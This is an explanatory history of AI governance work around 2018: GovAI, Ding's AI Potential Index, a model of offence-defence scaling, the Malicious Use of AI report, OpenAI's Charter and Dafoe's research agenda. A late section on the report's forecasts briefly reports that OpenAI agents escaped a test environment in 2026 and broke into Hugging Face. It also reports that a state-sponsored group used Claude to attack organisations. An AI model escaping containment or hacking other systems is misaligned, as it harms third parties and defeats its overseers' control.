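# AI governance organisations in 2018: GovAI, Dafoe's research agenda and the bodies around them

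## The Governance of AI Program at Oxford, from late 2017 to the end of 2018

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the study of them. AI safety is the technical work of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. For example, an AI safety researcher might look for a training method that keeps a system from pursuing the wrong goal, and an AI governance researcher might ask whether rival companies would take the time to use it. In 2018 a small group of people, mostly at Oxford, Cambridge and the AI laboratory OpenAI, turned AI governance into a named field with its own organisations.

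The Governance of AI Program, or GovAI, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was one of the first AI governance organisations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction, using philosophy, mathematics and the sciences.

### From philosophy to politics

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far more capable than people might pose the hardest problem humanity has ever faced. His Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center followed in 2015, and Creighton's *Governing AI* (2018) described the Governance of AI Program as the main research programme to grow out of it. A second line of work began at Yale in 2016 with the Global Politics of AI Research Group, led by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had until then studied the causes of war, including the role of reputation and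 honour.

In a talk in Boston in 2017, while still at Yale, Dafoe explained why the technical work might not be enough. He offered as a plausible conjecture that giving an advanced system the right values is manageable if its developers can test the finished system thoroughly, much as drug companies run trials, but that in a race each developer fears losing the lead and cuts the testing short. Whether developers have the time and the incentive to test would then depend on relations between firms and between states. Dafoe supported his concern with an expected-value argument that extinction would also prevent all the lives that could have followed, so even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal of effort. He also cited a survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly.

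The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the program in its report on the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The program was to follow existing uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but concentrate on future advanced systems. Its name changed gradually during 2018. A report on China dated March already used the name "Centre for the Governance of AI", but Creighton still wrote of the "Program" in August. At the end of the year, GovAI described the name "Center" as a sign of its growth. GovAI now dates its founding to the Yale group of 2016 and treats 2018 as the year it became an academic centre at Oxford.

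### Staff, money and working methods

GovAI counted five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates, and one and a half project-manager posts shared by Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung in its annual report for 2018. Dafoe had given a larger number, "almost a dozen of us", in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018). He was most likely counting everyone working on the problem, whereas the annual report separates full-time researchers from affiliates. Many affiliates spent time in residence at Oxford while holding posts at places such as Yale and ETH Zurich.

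The largest sum in the annual report was a grant of up to £13.3 million to GovAI's parent institute, FHI. It came from the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million at once and earmarked more for recruitment, and the donation was the largest ever made to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists the grant as covering three years of work on AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-run future. The biggest portions went to a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt and to hiring in both biosecurity and the Governance of AI Program. The record gives no separate figure for the program,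 so GovAI's own budget cannot be inferred from the £13.3 million. GovAI received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund for a joint project with the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

The group put much of its effort into talking to people with power. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and Bostrom attended a technology summit that President Macron convened. The Center for the Governance of AI's *About us* page of January 2019 also listed events involving the German foreign office, the House of Lords and the US Congress. Researchers joined three working groups of the Partnership on AI, a body of technology companies and nonprofits. These covered safety-critical systems, fairness and accountability,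 and labour and the economy. But Leung told Creighton in August 2018 that the uncertainties were still too great for firm near-term policy recommendations, and that much of the work was framing the questions.

The group produced more than ten pieces that year, including a report on malicious uses of AI, Dafoe's research agenda for the field, and Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", in which some level of technology would by default devastate civilisation. Two other pieces, one on China and one on the balance between attack and defence, are good examples of the group's method because each turned a loose public claim into something a reader could calculate.

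### Ding's index of AI potential

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI, and talk soon spread of an arms race that China was winning. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used Chinese-language documents to dispute that belief and three others: that the plan was the start of China's AI planning, that the effort was monolithic and top-down, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics or safety. For instance, the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared. The evidence on safety was more mixed. Researchers at the technology company Tencent had helped write a book that called for strong regulation, but only one of the more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, worked at a Chinese institution.

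To test the claim that China was winning, Ding built an "AI Potential Index" based on four drivers of AI development. For each driver, Ding chose one or more proxy measures, calculated each country's percentage of the world total on each measure, and averaged the percentages to get a driver score. The index is the mean of the four driver scores, so a score of 100 would mean that one country held all the world's AI capability.

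| Driver | Stand-ins (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; financing for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at the AAAI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment 2012–2016; start-up funding 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
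| Index | Mean of the four | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Some people, including Qi Lu, chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that lead would prove decisive. Ding therefore calculated how much weight data would need for the two countries to tie, and put it at over four times the weight of each other driver. The true threshold on these figures is a little higher, at about 5.2 times (2.29 squared), because Ding multiplied the data score by 2.29 and divided the other scores by the same number.

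Ding called the index a first cut, and its proxies are rough. He used phone users to represent data only because he could find no comparable American figure for data itself. Estimates of Chinese firms' share of the world's AI financing ranged from 6.6% in one source to 33% in another. Using the second source's figures for both countries raises China's score only to about 19, which still leaves the United States ahead. The American lead depends much more on the hardware score and the decision to weight all four drivers equally than on the choice of financing source.

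Press coverage emphasised the ratio over the caveats. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) presented a share of world resources as a measure of quality, though it also quoted Ding's more modest conclusion that some of the rhetoric about China's progress was "overblown". Ding later moved away from this kind of measurement. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) argued that assessments centred on innovation are misleading about long-run economic growth because they neglect how well a country spreads new technology through its economy. That criticism also applies to the 2018 index, since chips, experts and start-ups are poor measures of adoption by ordinary firms.

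### How the offence-defence balance scales

Ding compared two countries at one moment, while Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how security changes when both sides grow stronger together. GovAI listed their paper, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, as a manuscript in 2018. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, and many scholars of war think conflict is more likely when attacking is easy. Garfinkel and Dafoe dropped the assumption, found in one older definition, that the balance is a fixed ratio. Under that assumption, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, then $6 million will overcome $2 million.

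They began with a "contest success function", F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success for any investments A by the attacker and D by the defender. One can then hold the ratio of A to D constant, increase both, and see whether the attacker does better or worse.

Their cyberattack model concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Let a system contain N flaws, and let each unit of effort uncover one flaw on average, at random and independently for the two sides. The expected number of zero days is

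E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The left-hand factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides invest equally, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days when each side invests 2 units, 2.5 at 5 units, 1.6 at 8 units and none at 10. Equal increases in investment help the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones, a pattern the paper calls "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

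An invasion follows the same pattern. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. To break through, the attacker needs a local advantage, which an old rule of thumb puts at three to one, but only a limited number of troops can be useful in one place. When both armies are small, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. As both grow, the defender gets close to that limit everywhere, and the attacker can no longer gain the advantage it needs. For example, if the front has ten points, each point has room for one unit of force and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, then 1.2 units break through when each army has two units, and none do when each has five.

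Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the cyberattack model to automated tools for finding software flaws, which in effect multiply the effort of both sides. Such tools should help attackers at first and could later help defenders. If the tools also tend to find the same flaws as one another, the advantage shifts further toward defence. The short-run effect is therefore ambiguous, and in the long run defenders win only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. This condition matters because the simple model assumes a fixed stock of flaws. The model also ignores the time people take to write and install a fix, since it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence was unlikely to follow the same pattern of early gains for attackers and later gains for defenders.

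### One funder and one community

One objection to how GovAI began is that a single funder and a single intellectual community had too much say over which questions the new field would study. Open Philanthropy's general grant to FHI in 2017 helped pay for the program before the large award of 2018. Donations from Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk also helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants for AI safety research. The community was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Dafoe addressed its members as fellow believers in his Boston talk, and GovAI staff gave six talks at its conferences in 2018. A field that recruits from this movement may adopt its priorities, especially its emphasis on extinction and the far future, and neglect people whom AI already harms.

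Dafoe's partial answer, given in Boston, was that long-term problems often look like present ones "magnified a hundred-fold", so work on one helps with the other. He listed for Wiblin dangers that could follow from existing technology alone: mass unemployment, a few dominant firms, universal surveillance, and sensors good enough to find the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. This answers the charge that the group cared only about science fiction, but not the worry about who chooses the questions, since the same people drew up both lists. Anyone can check Ding's shares and Garfinkel and Dafoe's equations, whoever paid for them, so the funder's influence is more likely to lie in what the group chose to study.

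### GovAI after 2018

GovAI grew steadily at Oxford. For 2019 it reported seven researchers, sixteen affiliates and a new fellowship that drew more than 250 applications for five places. By the end of 2020 it had nine researchers and twenty-one affiliates.

In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford ruled out a dual appointment, and GovAI needed him there to remain a university centre. GovAI gave this account in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, adding that independence would mean less administration and that most of its members already worked outside Oxford. A reader objected that a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could hardly study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from related decisions, and that it wanted a board on which neither industry,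 policy nor academia held a majority. One suggestion in the discussion was to require the whole board's consent for money from outside effective altruism.

The range of funders widened, but the balance between them changed less. *GovAI Annual Report 2021* acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn and several smaller sources. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and just over $770,000 from the two other funders listed.

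FHI closed in April 2024, and Bostrom left Oxford. The closure was apparently due to decisions by the university's Faculty of Philosophy, according to a news report preserved on Longterm Wiki.

Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe in 2021, is still GovAI's executive director, with John Halstead as director of research and Anderljung as principal researcher. GovAI's *Team* page lists Dafoe as an affiliate and as senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Leung is chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI. The board consists of two university academics, one of them Ding, along with the interim head of a Georgetown research centre and a technology entrepreneur. This makeup roughly fits the 2021 aim.

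GovAI now has offices in Washington and London. GovAI (2026) reported that its research team grew from eleven to seventeen during 2025 and that seventy-four people took part in its three-month fellowships. Its work has become far more specific than Leung could promise in 2018. For example, a report by Luca Righetti on AI and bioterrorism estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI enabled an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks. Other GovAI researchers study how outside reviewers could check whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments, and how governments might measure AI's effects on jobs.

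## February to April 2018: the Malicious Use report and OpenAI's Charter

GovAI's report on malicious uses of AI appeared in February 2018 and began at a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI chaired the workshop with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival. Experts on AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism discussed possible attacks and then possible defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and practical. Brundage and Avin led the drafting and sent the draft to everyone who had attended. Cussins (2018) wrote in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* that the report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, though GovAI wrote that it and FHI had "largely prepared" the report.

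*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered only techniques that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and only deliberate harm, in which someone uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine another's security. It excluded accidents, unintended bias, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and harm from competition without malicious intent, such as a race in which developers neglect safety. The report called these threats urgent but left them to others. OpenAI addressed such races in its Charter seven weeks later.

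### How AI changes an attack

Brundage and colleagues argued from a few properties of AI systems that existing threats would expand, because more people could carry out an attack and repeat it more often. They called a trained system "efficient" if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. AI software also spreads quickly, because researchers publish their methods and others can often reproduce a new algorithm within weeks.

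New threats arise because AI can do some things that no person can, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and because AI systems have weaknesses of their own. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it. Brundage and colleagues also expected the typical attack to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace, since an attacker could send a machine instead of going in person.

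| Type of security | Existing threats that AI could expand | New threats |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyberattacks that need a lot of skilled labour | Impersonation with synthetic speech; attacks on weaknesses in AI systems |
| Physical | Attacks with drones and other weapons | Crashing autonomous vehicles; swarms of thousands of small drones |
| Political | Surveillance, propaganda and doctored video | Manipulation that draws on automated analysis of people's moods and beliefs |

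Phishing shows how automation weakens the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. A phishing message tricks its reader into giving up information or money. Generic messages rarely succeed, but they cost almost nothing to send, so attackers profit by sending them in bulk. In spear phishing, the attacker researches the target and tailors the message to them. This works more often but takes skilled labour, which limits how many people an attacker can target.

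Automation can change which method an attacker prefers. If each message costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget B yields pB/c victims on average, so the attacker prefers the method with the higher p/c. Suppose a tailored message succeeds 100 times as often as a generic one but costs 1,000 times as much. The generic method then yields ten times as many victims. If software makes tailoring 100 times cheaper, the tailored method yields ten times as many instead. The attacker also gains new targets. Attacking someone from whom the attacker could take v is profitable only if pv exceeds c, so the minimum worthwhile v for a tailored attack falls to a hundredth of its former level.

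In 2018 the evidence for this mechanism came from demonstrations. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets tailored to their recipients, many of whom clicked on the link included. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at the Black Hat security conference expected one within a year.

### Rethinking openness

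Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- AI researchers should take seriously the dual-use nature of their work, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
- A wider range of people should join the discussion.

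The Malicious Use report also proposed four areas for research: lessons from cybersecurity, different models of openness, a culture of responsibility among researchers, and new technical and legal defences. The lessons from cybersecurity included "red teaming", in which an organisation's own experts attack its systems to find weak points.

The proposal on openness would have required the most of AI researchers, who usually published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result, as security researchers do when they give a company time to fix a flaw. The options included assessing the risks of sensitive work before publication and sharing some results only with organisations that met standards of security and ethics. Another was "central access", in which customers would use a model through a provider's service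 without receiving the model. Researchers can also choose how much to publish, from a rough idea to working code to a trained model with instructions, and each is easier to misuse than the last.

Less openness has drawbacks, because researchers build on one another's published work and a company could cite security to hide results from its competitors. Brundage and colleagues replied that anyone who withholds work for security reasons should explain why in public, so that others can judge the explanation. A harder problem is that secrecy may not stop the most dangerous attackers. Brundage and colleagues conceded that well-funded groups could steal code, and expected a mix of measures to reduce the risk mainly from less capable groups. They also warned against copying the export controls on cryptography, which, like AI, consists of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate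 uses. They still disagreed with one another about a good deal, and on openness they offered questions for study instead of rules.

### The forecasts in hindsight

The five-year period ended in early 2023, so later events test the direction of the forecasts better than their timing. In one scenario, chatbots eventually posed as a real person on a video call. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a call with fabricated versions of colleagues. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. Brundage and colleagues were right about both kinds of attack, though they perhaps expected them a little too soon.

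They also expected AI to speed up the search for software flaws, for attackers and defenders alike. In one scenario, the new tools first protected large companies and governments, then reached criminals, who used them to hold older phones and household devices to ransom. The first half of this scenario fits Ball's (2026) account, in *The Silent Consensus*, of an urgent effort to fix critical flaws that AI systems had found in core internet infrastructure. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described a spate of hacks, but the use of AI in some of them was only suspected. Brundage and colleagues had warned that a successful attack often leaves no sign of whether a person, a simple program or an AI system carried it out.

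In one of the most serious incidents of 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No malicious user was involved. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for public oversight of OpenAI, the attack involved over 17,000 individual actions. The incident combined the automated hacking that Brundage and colleagues feared with the kind of accident they had excluded from their report, so a policy aimed only at bad actors would not have covered it.

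### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018 to explain how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which depends on what systems can do rather than whether they think as people do. The definition is vague, since a system that surpassed people at all office work but could not repair a roof might or might not qualify, depending on how one adds up the value of different jobs. OpenAI (2025) still cited it in a letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced this clause until its apparent end in April 2026.

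In the Charter's first principle, on who benefits from AI, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee does for a beneficiary. Humanity can't sue, so the force of this promise depended on OpenAI's status as a nonprofit, whose charitable purpose state attorneys general can enforce. OpenAI also expected to need a great deal of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

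The principle on long-term safety contained the stop-and-assist clause, but the principle on technical leadership was in tension with it. OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is plausible, since governments and other companies have more reason to listen to an organisation that builds leading systems. But an organisation that tries to stay at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

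The last principle was cooperation with other institutions. OpenAI said it was then publishing most of its research, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. When OpenAI launched in 2015, co-founder Sam Altman had said that anything it developed would be available to everyone.

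### How the stop-and-assist clause could work

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the leading project believed this promise, it would have one fewer rival to fear and could spend more time on testing.

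OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether a rival qualified, so by default it would decide itself, although its employees and investors could lose a lot of money if a rival did. Even an impartial judge would need to estimate a rival's chances from research that the rival keeps secret. "Value-aligned" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the aims of the people running the project or to the behaviour of their systems.

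If a project must have solved alignment and monitoring to count as "safety-conscious", OpenAI might have no project to assist. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in 2026 that no laboratory had solved them well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The clause is also hard to apply when several projects are close. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, which is possible because more than one company could succeed. Both rivals meet the example trigger, but neither is clearly ahead of OpenAI, and the Charter contains no rule for choosing between them. If OpenAI joined the more careful rival, its help might put that rival ahead. But if the help made little difference, OpenAI would only have stopped competing as a careful developer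 itself and improved the less careful rival's chances.

### The policy team and GPT-2

Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, who co-wrote the Malicious Use report, presented the report and OpenAI's Charter to Congress on 18 April 2018. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he argued that traditional controls do not suit AI because software spreads easily and runs on standard hardware. He wanted developers to adopt an "adversary mindset" and think twice before releasing anything that others could easily misuse, and suggested that such norms could later become templates for law. He also asked for more funded doctoral places and for a government agency to measure progress in AI, and offered to run a workshop in Washington on malicious use.

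Clark went on to lead OpenAI's policy team, and Brundage joined it from FHI later in 2018. The team studied the effects of OpenAI's models and helped decide how to release them. Clark left around the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who had also co-written the Malicious Use report. Brundage stayed until October 2024, when OpenAI also disbanded the AGI readiness team he advised.

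GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, was the first major test of the new ideas about publication. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and quoting the Charter's sentence on publishing less. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August, while sharing the larger models with a few research partners. It released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was close to what the Malicious Use report had proposed, since OpenAI assessed the risks before publication, explained its reasons and gave selected groups early access.

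The delay gained only a few months, because in August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full-size model. This supports the 2018 claim that AI methods spread quickly. The lack of misuse is harder to interpret, since the delay may have given others time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

### The Charter in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. While the plans were still changing, Not For Private Gain listed the fate of the stop-and-assist clause as "Unknown". The attorneys general of California and Delaware then set conditions for allowing the change. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, Delaware's conditions included a commitment that the new company would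 use the Charter's principles. Not For Private Gain concluded that the clause had survived, and noted that the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

These conditions give the Charter more legal weight than it had as a voluntary statement. The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court in a dispute, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. A court would still have to decide what "value-aligned" means. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. The new wording matches the Charter's mission, which never included that word, so the edit did not weaken the Charter's promises on safety.

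Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, set out new principles on 26 April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and omits the stop-and-assist clause. As the closest substitute, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais pointed out the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The Decoder argued that the list also served to justify OpenAI's business decisions, because a company that gives everyone access to AI can call this decentralisation while remaining a central provider.

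Altman also called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but he credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from each. The delay may still have been reasonable even though the model proved harmless, because OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019.

Altman did not withdraw the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. This and Delaware's condition suggest that the clause is still in effect, even though Altman no longer lists it among the company's guiding principles.

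By November 2026 OpenAI was proposing a different answer to the danger of a race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on these limits and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. These limits would bind every participating laboratory, including the leader, whereas the stop-and-assist clause binds only OpenAI and depends on a rival's progress.

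Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. In its standard form it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words in a text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. The measure covers only text prediction, so laboratories would still have to work out how a given score compares with human ability.

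Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. In OpenAI's favour, it said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic also slowed down without waiting for an agreement. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

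## August 2018: Dafoe's research agenda

In its Charter, OpenAI tried to address a race to build AGI with a promise about its own conduct. Four months later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) listed what researchers would need to find out before firms and states could avoid such a race. Dafoe had written a first draft in July 2017, and GovAI published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. While still working on it, he described it to Wiblin and Harris as "a research landscape document". The description fits, since much of the 53-page text consists of open questions.

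Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritised extreme risks, including many effective altruists. He concentrated on these risks because they often need early attention and markets are less likely to deal with them. He did not rank the questions because he thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests, and he warned that some topics lay beyond his expertise. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk for machine-learning researchers, he said it was a common misunderstanding that studying extreme risks implies believing them likely. He was right, but a funder choosing between problems still needs some estimate of how likely each one is.

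### Transformative AI and four catastrophes

Dafoe defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Open Philanthropy had used the term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, while others used it for AI that would reorganise a single industry. Dafoe chose a middle position because great changes can start small. The first steam engines, for example, would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He admitted that a broader term might distract researchers from the largest effects.

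His definition of AGI also differs from the one in OpenAI's Charter. Dafoe defines AGI as AI that can reason broadly across domains, so an AGI might reason less well than an adult, and a collection of narrow systems might transform the world without AGI. Other researchers soon took up the term "transformative AI". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could automate. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years. The share of tasks is easy to ask about in a survey, but it leaves out the political and military power in Dafoe's definition of transformative AI.

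Dafoe named four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, cheap sensors and autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without needing the consent of soldiers.
- **War between great powers.** A state might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
- **Misaligned superhuman AI.** Developers might build very capable systems whose goals do not fully match human values.
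- **Erosion of values through competition.** Each actor might repeatedly give up some of what it ultimately wants in order to keep up with its rivals.

He called these risks negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A laboratory that skips a safety test gains all the time it saves but bears only a small part of the danger. Institutions can correct this by changing the laboratory's incentives, and Dafoe thought the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for managing the risks. This is partly true by definition, since institutions that failed to control the risks would not be the right ones, but the more substantial part of the claim is that without good institutions, safety might take "a technical miracle". The idea of an externality fits some of the four risks better than others. A dictator who uses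 AI to crush dissent, for example, intends the harm and may already control the institutions meant to prevent it.

### Bottlenecks, overhangs and the cost of safety

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like studying the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may harm one another. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up a master plan that they might all accept.

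One technical question was whether progress would come gradually or in jumps. Suppose that progress depends on computing power X, data Y and algorithms Z, and that none of them can substitute for another. Dafoe expressed this as

progress = MIN(X, Y, Z)

If computing power (X) is 9, data (Y) is 7 and algorithms (Z) are 2, progress is 2. Doubling the computing power changes nothing, because algorithms are the bottleneck. If a new algorithm raises Z to 6, progress triples at once. The previously unused computing power and data are an "overhang". If Z rises further, to 10, progress stops at 7 and data becomes the bottleneck. An observer who looked only at results would see a long pause and then a jump, which would leave governments little time to respond.

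Dafoe gave digitised textbooks and the internet as examples of a data overhang, and developers later trained large language models on such text. But the formula exaggerates the jumps, because developers can often use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. Dafoe also cited sceptics, including the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued against a sudden, general leap in one place.

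A second function, which he called the "safety production function", relates the safety of a system to the money, talent, computing power and evaluation time its developers put in, and to norms that encourage people to report risks. Nobody knew its shape in 2018, so Dafoe listed people's views on how much it would cost to make advanced AI safe. On the "easy" view, safety adds 1–10% to the cost of development; on the "medium" view, 10–100%; and on the "hard" view, more than 100%.

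These percentages determine whether a careful developer can stay ahead. Suppose a system takes 20 months to build and the leading laboratory is three months ahead of its rival. If safety adds 5% to the time, the leader loses one month and still finishes first. If it adds 50%, the leader loses ten months and can be careful without falling behind only if the rival is careful too, which may require a binding rule. If it adds 150%, the delay is 30 months, and someone would have to hold back every competing project for years. The need for radical institutions therefore grows with the time safety adds and with the reward for being slightly ahead.

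Dafoe also noted a more hopeful version of the medium view, in which a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation that correct companies' incentives. He pointed out that this works only if recoverable accidents happen before an unrecoverable one.

He distinguished two kinds of risk that safety researchers might confuse. An accident risk comes from one system that does something its designers did not want, such as a boat-racing program that collected points by driving in circles. A systemic risk comes from the way many actors and systems affect one another. For example, AI might make nuclear war more likely by changing the military balance before states have worked out new understandings, even if every system worked as intended and nobody misused one. A better training method might prevent some accidents, but it would do little to reduce this kind of risk. Both kinds differ from misuse,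 the subject of the Malicious Use report, which requires someone who wants to do harm.

### Why a race rewards too little caution

Dafoe sees a large gain from being ahead of others as the defining feature of a technology race. That gain can make everyone less careful. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. A carefully built system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and a hastily built one has a 20% chance. If both rivals behave the same way, each wins half the time, but if only one hurries, it wins 90% of the time.

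| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of being careful | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected value of hurrying | 72 | 40 |

Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 40 instead of 47.5. But if one has such a large lead that it wins 95% of the time even when it is careful, care is worth about 90 to it and hurrying at most 80. This is why many people believe that races are more dangerous when the lead is narrow.

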